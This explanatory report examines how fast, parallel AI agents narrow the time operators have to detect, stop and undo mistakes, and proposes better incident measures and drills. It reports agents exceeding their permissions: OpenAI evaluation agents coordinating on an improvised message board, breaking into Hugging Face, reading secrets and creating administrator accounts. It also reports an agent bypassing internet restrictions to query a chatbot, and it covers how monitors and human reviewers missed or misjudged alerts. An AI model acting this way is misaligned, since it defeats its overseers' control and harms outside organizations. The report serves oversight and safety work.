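# Fast, parallel AI agents and the time left to notice and reverse their mistakes

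## How speed and parallel work make an agent's mistakes harder to reverse

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems (files, databases, accounts, markets) with little or no step-by-step approval. Companies use agents to write software and conduct business, and people use them for personal tasks (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Agents make mistakes, as people and older software do. A mistake can be reversed in practice only if someone notices and stops it while its effects can still be undone.

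Agents act much faster than the people responsible for them can react. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, the Columbia University computer scientist Kostis Kaffes writes that the danger is mistakes that happen "quietly, quickly, and at scale", and that hours or days may pass before anyone notices them. This is his judgment as a systems researcher, and he gives no measurements.

### A wrong price in a shop

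Suppose an online shop sells 20,000 products and uses an agent to keep its prices in line with a supplier's file. The shop runs twenty copies of the agent, each handling its own part of the catalogue. Each running copy is called an instance, and instances may share the same model, instructions and tools. One morning the supplier starts quoting prices without the 20 percent sales tax. The instances copy the new figures as before, and every product they update is listed at a sixth below its proper price.

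The first wrong price appears at 9:00, and at 9:30 a customer writes to ask whether the offer is genuine. The time to detect runs from a wrong action to the first signal, from a person or a program, that something is wrong. Here it is 30 minutes. A manager reads the message, traces the cause and switches the instances off at 9:45. The time to stop runs from the first signal until no further wrong actions take effect, including any time the message sits unread. Here it is 15 minutes. The total delay, L, is the time to detect plus the time to stop, which is 45 minutes in this case.

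The time it takes to stop the instances counts toward the delay because corrections don't last while they are still running. If the manager corrects a price by hand at 9:35, an instance will change it back to the wrong price the next time it checks that price against the file.

The undo window, W, is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse its effects at acceptable cost. For a wrongly priced order, the window closes at dispatch, even though the price field in the database stays editable for years. Until the order leaves the warehouse, the shop can cancel it with an apology. After that, it must bear the loss or ask the customer to send the goods back. If parcels leave two hours after an order, a total delay, L, of 45 minutes fits inside the window. But if the same run starts at midnight and makes the same mistake, the customer's message waits until staff arrive at 8:00,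 and the night's parcels leave at 6:00, then L is at least eight hours and W is at most six.

A mistake can be reversed only if the total delay is shorter than the window, but that alone is not enough. The reversal also takes time and requires a record of the old prices. Each wrong action has its own window, so the earliest errors are the closest to becoming permanent when the alarm comes. For some actions, such as an email to a customer, the window W is close to zero, so noticing the mistake sooner will not help.

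*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a real case in which nearly all of the delay came after the alarm. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

### Speed, numbers and shared causes

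A clerk who retypes one price every two minutes changes 22 products in the 45 minutes before the manager acts. She also pauses, talks to colleagues and may wonder why everything has become cheaper. An instance that changes a price every six seconds gets through 450 products in that time. The manager reacts as quickly as before, but far more happens between chances to step in. Some mistakes leave no chance at all, as when one coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the same point about the people who supervise agents, who must follow a mass of intermediate steps that arrive faster than they can meaningfully review.

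Operators can restore the pauses by requiring a person's approval at set points, but this slows the work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for human input, which gives operators a strong incentive to remove the approvals. Greater reliability adds to that incentive. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session with the company's coding agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

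Parallel work multiplies the changes made per minute. Twenty instances change 200 prices a minute, so by 9:45 the shop has 9,000 wrong prices, nearly half its catalogue. A clerk working at her usual pace would need 300 hours to correct them by hand. More errors can also lead the shop to notice the problem sooner, because more customers see odd prices and one of them may write in. This happens only if the first sign of trouble depends on the number of errors. A daily sales report, for example, arrives at the same hour however many prices are wrong.

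Instances of an agent can make correlated errors, which tend to occur together because the instances share a cause. Twenty clerks would misread different lines of the supplier's file, some too high and some too low, and one of them would probably ask about the tax. Twenty instances of one model, given the same instructions and file, tend to read it alike. Comparing their work then doesn't reveal the mistake, and their agreement can look like confirmation. A different model might well have made the same error, because the file is part of the shared cause. Pistillo and colleagues raise a related worry that automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee.

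Uniform errors are quicker to correct than unrelated ones. If every wrong price is low by the same factor, one rule corrects all 9,000 of them, but it can't bring back parcels that have already shipped.

Instances can also affect each other directly. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How many agents run at once

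Anthropic is one of two AI developers that have published figures on their own use of agents. It released its count in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. At any given moment in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research or engineering on the company's main internal platform, and agents made more than a billion decisions that month, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. If the two figures cover the same agents, the platform handled more than 22,000 decisions a minute, but each agent made only about one every 80 seconds on average. The volume therefore came from the number of agents rather than their average speed, though the average could conceal bursts of very rapid action.

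Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every agent action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which works out to more than 21,000 in the month. This rate doesn't measure how often the agents were wrong, because a monitor that looks for threats would probably let through an ordinary mistake such as a wrong price.

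OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running by an agent as one workday. In June 2026 its research agents still logged fewer workdays than its researchers. By mid-August they were logging 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), the figure had reached 5.7, as Pistillo and colleagues note. At that ratio, agents run for almost 46 hours for every eight hours a researcher works. A researcher who did nothing but watch the agents could spend about ten seconds on each minute of their work.

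An average of 46 hours a day means only about two agents running at any moment for each researcher, but use is uneven. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI put daily use in October, at list prices, at $2,400 for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. A limit based on a firm's average user will therefore fit its heaviest users badly.

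In the largest single deployment in these sources, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of words), which the Apollo researchers equate to roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading for one person. Nobody had to read all of it to check the answer, because a program could verify the result. Few business tasks can be checked this way, and unlike a false step in a proof, a mistake in one can have physical consequences, such as parcels being shipped.

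All these numbers come from the companies themselves, and AI developers are probably among the heaviest users of agents. Much of the work is also software, where engineers normally keep earlier versions and so have a long time to undo a bad edit. A shop or bank with fifty agents writing to live accounts may find mistakes harder to reverse than an AI laboratory with 30,000 agents.

### Whether the problem is old

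Engineers may object that fast, hard-to-reverse mistakes predate AI agents. A database administrator can wipe a table with one line of code, faster than any agent could work through the rows. Traders automated their selling long before language models existed, and in the flash crash of May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour.

US government auditors described the same hazard in office software. By December 2022, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government, had 119 active bots that copied data, filled in forms and sent emails by simulating a person's actions. In *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), the GSA Office of Inspector General warned that bots perform thousands of read, write and deletion actions so quickly that staff may struggle to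 identify errors "before serious damage is done". For example, a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before the agency notices.

The example was hypothetical, but the auditors found real gaps in the checks. GSA's own policy required baseline monitoring of each bot, weekly reviews of its logs and a yearly review of its security. The bot program never developed the monitoring and did not complete the yearly reviews. The staff who ran the bots could not review the logs because nobody had given them access. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA dropped all three from the policy. GSA officials later accepted the auditors' recommendations, but not all of their finding.

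The objection is therefore right about speed and volume. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because at least one large organization had a written account of the old problem and still did not monitor its bots.

Unlike a script, an agent has an open-ended choice of actions. A script does what its author wrote, so someone can read it before it runs, try it on a copy of the data, see which records it will touch and prepare the reverse script. The operator can know W in advance and build an alarm for the particular errors the script might make. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents rule out this kind of preparation by design, because developers build them to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, and nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures beforehand. Thorough testing of many-step behavior also costs much more than testing single answers.

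Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment, similar to the shop example, that illustrates the difference. Anthropic gave Claude an office vending machine to run, asking it to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees asked for them. In a later version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A pricing script with a bad formula could also have sold the cubes at a loss, but employees could not have persuaded it to give discounts, and it would not have ordered fish.

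The time an operator has to undo an action therefore depends on which action the agent chooses. An agent assigned to correct a shop's prices, with access to the shop's mailbox, might also write to customers and promise them the lower price. The operator has hours to reverse the price changes but almost no time to take back the promise, and an alarm that monitors prices will not detect the promise.

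An agent's flexibility can also help its operator. An agent might notice that prices across a whole catalogue have fallen by a sixth overnight and ask a person about it, whereas an ordinary script would do so only if its author had thought of that case. How much agents differ from scripts also depends on their permissions. If an agent can write only to one price field, its operator can, as with a script, list most of what might go wrong and estimate how long each change will stay reversible.

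## Measuring how long it takes to notice a mistake and stop it

To know whether the total delay fits inside the undo window, an operator has to measure it, usually by piecing it together from logs, messages and people's memories. Software companies have measured such delays for years as part of incident management, the process that engineers follow when a service fails. Their measures only partly fit agents, and averages of them are unreliable even for ordinary outages.

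### Where each clock starts and ends

Three measures are in common use, each an average over many incidents.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock ends |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect (MTTD) | The fault begins | The first alert or report arrives |
| Mean time to acknowledge (MTTA) | The alert arrives | A person confirms having taken it on |
| Mean time to repair (MTTR) | The fault begins, the alert arrives or the repair work begins, depending on the company | The service works again, or engineers have removed the cause |

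The last row is loose because companies use MTTR to mean different things. The R can stand for repair, recovery, resolution or response. Suppose the shop's manager opens the customer's 9:30 message at 9:40, switches the instances off at 9:45 and finishes restoring the prices at 11:00. The time to detect is 30 minutes and the time to acknowledge is 10. The time to repair is 120 minutes from the first wrong price, 90 from the message or 75 from the start of the repair at 9:45. Three companies could report three different figures for the same incident, so comparing one company's MTTR with another's means little unless both publish when their measurements start and end.

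MTTR (mean time to repair) came to software from machine maintenance, where an average makes sense. If a pump averages 999 hours of running between failures and one hour per repair, it is available 999/(999 + 1) = 99.9 percent of the time. Over a given period, availability depends only on total downtime, which is the mean repair time multiplied by the number of failures.

An agent's mistakes can be harder to notice than a pump's failure, because a failed pump stops working. The shop's website worked all morning while the instances filled it with wrong prices, so a monitor that checks whether the service is up would have recorded no incident. MTTR runs until the shop has repaired the damage, whereas the total delay, L, ends at 9:45, once no further wrong actions take effect. An operator needs both, because restoring the old prices also uses up part of the undo window, but only L measures how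 long the damage kept growing.

### Three parts of the delay

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a finer division, in which AI companies would report the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to mitigation. This report calls the first interval the time to detect and the other two together the time to stop. In the shop, the three intervals last 30, 10 and 5 minutes.

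Ending the measurement at "mitigation" can understate how long a mistake lasted. A person may issue a stop command long before the last instance stops, and actions already in a queue may take effect afterwards. A safer endpoint is the last wrong action that took effect, which an operator can usually find in the logs of the system that received it.

The division is useful because each part has its own causes. The time from action to flag depends heavily on when a monitor reads the agent's work. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that some of the company's monitors read an agent's whole conversation within about 30 minutes of its end. Long runs delay detection even with a monitor this fast, because it waits for the run to end. If an agent makes a mistake five minutes into an eight-hour run, the monitor may not flag it until almost eight and a half hours later.

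The time from flag to review depends on how many people are free to look. Anthropic has reported that its reviews almost always happen within a week of an agent's activity, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That may be fast enough to find patterns of misbehavior, but it is too slow for a shop whose parcels leave after two hours. A burst of flags makes the wait longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing the queue would take 100 weeks, though they grant that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Flags arrive together when an incident involves many instances, so the average review time in quiet months is a poor guide to the wait during such an incident.

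The time from review to stop depends on whether the reviewer understands the flag and has both the authority and a working tool to halt the run. This step is easy to overlook because a person is already handling the problem, but it accounted for nearly all of the delay in OpenAI's September incident.

### An agent that reached an outside chatbot

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's summary, the run ended "2.5 hours later", which could mean 2.5 hours after the run was flagged or after the review began.

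Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The times in *Durum ciddi*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, agree. The agent obtained its outside answer at 09:50, the monitor raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, a reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run ended at 12:34.

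The parts are therefore 12, 3 and 149 minutes, and the total delay is 164 minutes. The 149 minutes from review to stop made up 91 percent of the total. If OpenAI's monitor had been twice as fast, it would have saved six minutes. Even if it had raised the alert in the same second as the action, the agent would have kept running for more than two and a half hours.

According to Business Standard, the wait was long because OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they should stop it. A month earlier, after the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI had published a plan for this situation. Its monitors were to notify staff within 30 minutes, and if the people on call could not establish within another 30 minutes that a flag was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. In September the monitors notified staff in 12 minutes. Under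 the plan, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32, but it continued for two more hours. A written time limit is unreliable until the people and the stopping tool have met it in practice.

The start of the detection time is less certain than its end. The 12-minute count begins when the first answer came back from outside. Before that, the agent had sent outside queries that timed out or failed. Earlier still, it had guessed that its task came from a public test, obtained a copy of the test's questions and searched them for the answer. If that search was the first wrong action, detection took longer than 12 minutes, by an unknown amount. OpenAI's choice is defensible, since the breach of the network boundary was the serious matter. But an operator who wants to compare incidents should set the rule for the starting point beforehand, because anyone choosing it afterwards will be tempted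 to make detection look faster.

After its first answer, the agent asked the chatbot 18 more questions. The count is small because a single agent was waiting for slow replies. In the same 164 minutes, the shop's twenty instances could have changed every price in the catalogue (the calculation is in the section on accumulated errors). OpenAI then paused training and most other use of its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes this second pause as part of a renewed effort to secure its tests.

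### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The July incident was far larger, and its timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that examined the incident with OpenAI's cooperation, the experiments that began on July 8 involved tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

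Hugging Face's side of the record contains about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, an average of one every 25 seconds over five full days. The 700 attacking agents averaged only about 25 actions each, so a person reading one agent's log would have had little idea of the scale of the whole attack.

OpenAI's technical report gives the times of the key events in Coordinated Universal Time. Agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on July 11. They ran their first command there at 16:07 that day, and less than 13 hours later they had administrative access to several groups of machines. The last dated steps against Hugging Face were on July 13. At 12:03 on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that led to the discovery, eight days and seven hours after agents first obtained confidential data.

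The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face lasted a little over two days and was already over when the alert came on July 19. A faster response to that alert would not have reduced the harm to the company, but stopping the evaluations after one of the earlier warnings might have.

The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems, where other agents were extending their access, and not the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed its intruder first and announced the incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. The companies connected the two incidents on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found stolen credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also recognized one of OpenAI's server names from its own investigation.

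The time to detect could therefore be about five days if it ends at the victim's announcement, eight if it ends at OpenAI's alert, or nine if it ends when OpenAI recognized that its agents were responsible. The definition used here is the time to the first signal that something is wrong, so the victim's announcement can count. But a signal that nobody connects with the agents doesn't lead their operator to respond, so the first signal anywhere and the first signal the operator understood are worth recording separately.

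OpenAI's responders began halting the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on July 19, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's internal stores (2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert), took control of an underlying machine (just under 4 hours after it) and created a new administrator account (4 hours and 45 minutes after it). Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on July 20. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the model family mainly involved, and on July 29 it shut down one more version that had come to light since. The stop could therefore be dated as early as July 19 or as late as July 29, depending on what counts as stopped.

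#### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had at least three opportunities to act before July 19. Agents posted the first request on an improvised message board on May 12, and on May 26 they began relaying traffic to the outside world. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. This was nearly eight weeks before July 20.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the internal server where agents get software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, at most 28 hours later. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and identified the message board, but the on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable late on July 4, and on July 5 responders investigating a new alert discovered the administrator-level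 compromise. They took the server offline that day, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on July 8.

The usual time measures don't show what went wrong with the June alert. The tool flagged the activity within about a day and people reviewed it promptly, but they misjudged what they had found. Agents taking a hacking test will set off hacking alarms, so the staff had an obvious innocent explanation, and if it had been right, stopping the run would have needlessly interrupted the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

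The July 5 response failed for another reason. Engineers repaired the server, closed the known weakness and restarted work, as they would after an ordinary break-in. But the agents still had the same kind of task and still tended to look for ways around obstacles, and they found another weakness. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at that time, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The July 5 stop ended within two days, so it hardly counts as the end of the delay. An incident record could keep the case open until the agents have run again for some time without repeating the behavior.

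OpenAI claims that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since deployed would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had enough time even with a response as slow as September's. But the system's developers knew what they were looking for, and tests on known incidents tend to make monitors look better than they are. The September alert supports the claim about detection speed, at least for one agent.

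Even the reconstruction has gaps. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, worked from the messages on the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agent runs. It warns that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that there was so much data that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's own list of events uses phrases such as "first confirmed". Investigators may have missed earlier wrong actions, so the true time to detect may be longer.

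### Delays in other incidents of 2026

Three other cases give some idea of how much these times vary. In July, Anthropic found that its models had breached the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. In Australia, an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal in June, and this came to light in August. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was briefer. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, and that the agents' instructions had not spelled out how they could use the open internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it.

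| Incident | Wrong action began | From action to first signal | From signal to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent and the outside chatbot | September 20 | 12 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| OpenAI agents on the package server | June 26 | At most 28 hours | About 8 days, until the server went offline |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | 8 days 7 hours, to OpenAI's alert | 5 hours 34 minutes, until OpenAI began halting runs |
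| Anthropic evaluations | April | About 3 months | – |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | About 2 months | – |
| UK AISI evaluation | – | – | About 1 hour |

The longest time to detect in the table is roughly ten thousand times the shortest. Detection was fastest in the chatbot case, where an automated monitor was following the run and had a specific rule to enforce. Anthropic, at the slow extreme, found the breaches only months after they had begun. Six cases cannot establish a pattern, and these six are public because the companies, their victims or journalists chose to write about them. Still, an operator planning for agents that nobody watches closely should expect detection to take weeks rather than minutes.

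### Why averages mislead

The mean of the five detection times in the table is about 32 days. Three of the incidents were detected far sooner and two much later, so the mean is not close to any of them. This happens whenever most durations are short and a few are very long, which is nearly always true of incident durations.

Suppose an operator records ten total delays in a quarter, in minutes: 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 18, 25, 40, 90 and 777. The mean is 100 minutes, and the median, the value with half the cases on either side, is 16.5. If every wrong action has an undo window of 120 minutes, nine delays fit with at least 30 minutes to spare and one misses by almost eleven hours. The mean doesn't show that miss, because it is also under 120. If the longest delay next quarter is 177 minutes and the other nine are unchanged, the mean falls by 60 percent to 40, but one delay in ten is still too long.

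The mean is still useful for estimating the total number of wrong actions in a quarter, because if instances make them at a steady rate, that number depends on the total delay, and so on the mean, just as a pump's downtime does. But how many mistakes can be reversed depends on how often L exceeds W, which can't be calculated from the mean alone.

Few operators have enough incidents to estimate a stable mean. Durations commonly have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) about twice as large as their mean. If a reform shortened every incident by a tenth, and an operator compared 80 incidents before it with 80 after, the standard error of the difference between the two means would be about 2 × √(2/80), or 32 percent of the mean. That is three times the size of the improvement, so the mean duration would appear to have risen about 38 percent of the time. With 800 incidents in each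 period, it would still appear to have risen about one time in six.

Štěpán Davidovič of Google reached much the same result by simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). SRE, or site reliability engineering, is Google's name for the work of keeping services running. He took the durations of real outages at three internet companies, split each company's incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10 percent and compared the means. Over many thousands of repetitions, the shortened group's mean was no better in roughly four runs out of ten for two of the companies, and in about one out of five for the third, which had many more incidents. Even when he shortened no incidents, one group's mean could be much lower by chance. He advised against using MTTR to judge whether a change had worked.

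Courtney Nash reached a similar view through the VOID (Verica Open Incident Database), a collection of public incident reports that she founded. Its 2021 report found that durations were strongly skewed, with more than half of the incidents over within two hours and a long tail of slower ones. The 2022 report, which drew on about 10,000 incident reports, found almost no relation between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company considered it. In an extreme example, an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, while the agent that consulted a chatbot ran for hours and sent 18 questions.

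These studies concern outages, which people nearly always notice sooner or later. Some of agents' mistakes are never found, so they never enter the average. Suppose the shop's instances make 100 separate mistakes in a year and the staff find 60. If the other 40 would all have taken longer to find than any of the 60, the recorded median understates the true median, which is the 50th shortest delay, five-sixths of the way up the recorded list. If the staff found fewer than 50, the true median would be longer than any delay on the list.

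DonanımHaber reports that after the September incident, OpenAI reviewed its records and found earlier attempts by agents to get out by a similar route. In some of them, the monitor had treated a fixed refusal from the outside service as evidence that the agent had no internet access, and so let the attempt pass. A separate detector for unusual network queries did not cover the environment where the agent was working. Without the September alert, those attempts would probably have gone uncounted.

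Searching harder for old mistakes can make the mean worse. If the operator with ten delays audits old logs and finds one mistake that went unnoticed for 90 days, the mean rises from 100 minutes to more than eight days, while the median rises from 16.5 minutes to 18. This gives a manager whose bonus depends on MTTD a good reason not to order the audit.

### What to record instead

For each incident, an operator can record the times of the first wrong action found in the logs, the first signal, the start of a person's review, the decision to stop, the last wrong action that took effect and, if the agents start again, the restart. The record can also include who noticed the mistake, since a customer's complaint and an operator's own alarm are very different kinds of detection, and the earliest signal that someone saw but set aside, with the reason. These last two entries would have changed the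 reading of the July case.

An operator can use such records to calculate, for each kind of action, the share of incidents in which the delay exceeded the undo window. Percentiles summarize the delays well. The 95th percentile is the time within which the operator stopped 95 percent of the mistakes, and it can be compared directly with W. Day and night should have separate figures, because the shop's delays of 45 minutes in the morning and eight hours after midnight average a little over four hours, which is far from both.

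Estimating a high percentile takes many incidents. With only ten, the estimated 95th percentile is just the longest delay so far. An operator needs 59 incidents to be 95 percent confident that the longest delay is at least as long as the true 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 delays are shorter is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. Most operators will not have 59 real incidents of one kind.

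They can create the data by planting errors. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies insert known flaws into agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the examiners already know. Planting errors solves two of the problems above, because the testers know exactly when each error was introduced and can count the ones nobody finds.

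The shop could add sixty dummy products with no stock, so that nobody can buy them, and over several months set each one's price a sixth too low at a random hour. Suppose the staff or their monitors catch 57 of these errors. The miss rate is 5 percent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. If each missed error is counted as having a longer delay than any caught one, the 95th percentile delay is the longest of the 57 recorded. With one more miss, the shop could not report a 95th percentile, only that it missed more than 5 percent of the errors. If the shop planted only twenty errors and caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

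Tests with planted errors should cover the whole process, from detecting an error to stopping the agent. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures into real records of agents' work, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who receive the flags. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. September's longest delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, a stage that testing the monitor alone does not cover. OpenAI has since begun to test its chain of alerts, according to DonanımHaber. A useful drill would require someone to halt a harmless run, both by day and at night, and would measure the time until the run's last action.

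Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well real errors are handled, because people and AI models, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, behave differently when they suspect a test. An operator can also plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had a correct alert and an accurate account of what the agents were doing, but nobody had planned for agents that organize themselves. Too many drills may also teach reviewers to assume that the next flag is another drill and respond slowly.

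## Finding out how long each change can still be undone

An operator learns the total delay, L, from incidents and drills, but can work out much of the undo window, W, before the agent starts, because W depends on the action and the system that receives it. The first step is to list everything the agent could do.

### Listing the actions

The list has to cover every change the agent's access allows, not only those it was told to make. An agent told to correct prices can do anything its tools, passwords and access keys allow, including any keys in files it can read. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks describe each agent as installed, with its model version, tools, credentials and operating environment. If the agent can communicate with another agent, the description also covers what that other agent may do on its behalf.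 A new tool or a credential with wider access can make the description invalid, and the operator then also has to review how long each change can be undone.

Each action on the list needs a judgment about how far someone can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing.
- R1: the agent or its operator can restore the earlier state exactly.
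- R2: a known further step, such as a refund, leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work.
- R4: nobody can reverse the action or make up for it.

A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. If a tool has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, uses the same rule. If the shop has a tool that records a returned item and emails the customer, the whole tool counts as irreversible because of the email.

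An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever is undoing the change has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A wrong price in the shop no longer meets the last condition once a customer sees it, so it belongs in R2.

The classes don't give times, so the operator has to add them. A real shop could get the figures from its carrier, its bank and its database administrator. Part of the shop's list might look like this, with invented figures.

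| Action | What closes the window | Undo window |
|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | Delivery | None |
| Change a price | Dispatch of the first order at that price | At least 2 hours |
| Pay a supplier | The bank's 16:00 cut-off | 7 hours for a payment at 9:00, 5 minutes for one at 15:55 |
| Delete a product record | Expiry of the last backup that contains it | 6 to 7 days, if the shop keeps each nightly backup for 7 days |
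| Rewrite a product description | A colleague's next edit | Unknown, perhaps minutes |

Agents work at all hours, so the shop should plan for the payment at 15:55. It should also subtract the time a reversal takes from the time available. On the morning the prices were wrong, the 45-minute delay and the 75-minute restoration used up the full two hours, so the manager should have cancelled the earliest orders before correcting any prices.

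Such lists are hard to get right. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing, and of the other 203 they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. Only two tools ended up in R1. This suggests that a first draft will overstate how much is reversible, though a coauthor's AI-assisted review doesn't establish which ratings are correct.

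Tool makers' labels are not a substitute. MCP lets them label a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for an action that someone can compensate for. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes, the results differed from their draft classification for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the labels would have gone ahead without the approval that the draft class required.

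An operator can sometimes find out whether a change can be undone by trying to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. In the versions they tested, text in a plain form field came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three. The time left to undo closing a tab therefore depends on the browser and on where the text was typed.

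### Four ways a window closes

Some changes can't be undone even immediately, because they have already reached someone else. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe an agent at a financial services firm that someone tricked into exporting 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left. A backup doesn't help in this case, because the firm never lost its own copy. Similarly, someone who sends a mistaken message can at best compensate, for example by sending a cancellation, because the recipient has still read the first message and may have acted on it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, treats compensation separately from true reversal.

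A window can also close when an action destroys the means of recovery. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a whole drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The defense is to save, before the action runs, whatever is needed to reverse it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that share data, a tool that deletes a database must first copy its structure and contents. The system discards that copy when the agent's session is made final, so the deletion can be undone only until then.

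When other people build on a change or copy it, it can become impossible to undo. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else in a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's work. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all four test files, while a merge that removed only the agent's change kept it. When both edits touched the same line, the merge program changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. There is no clear deadline for undoing this kind of change, because each later edit makes reversal a little harder. Sometimes one step by someone else is enough to prevent it. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place when its user asked.

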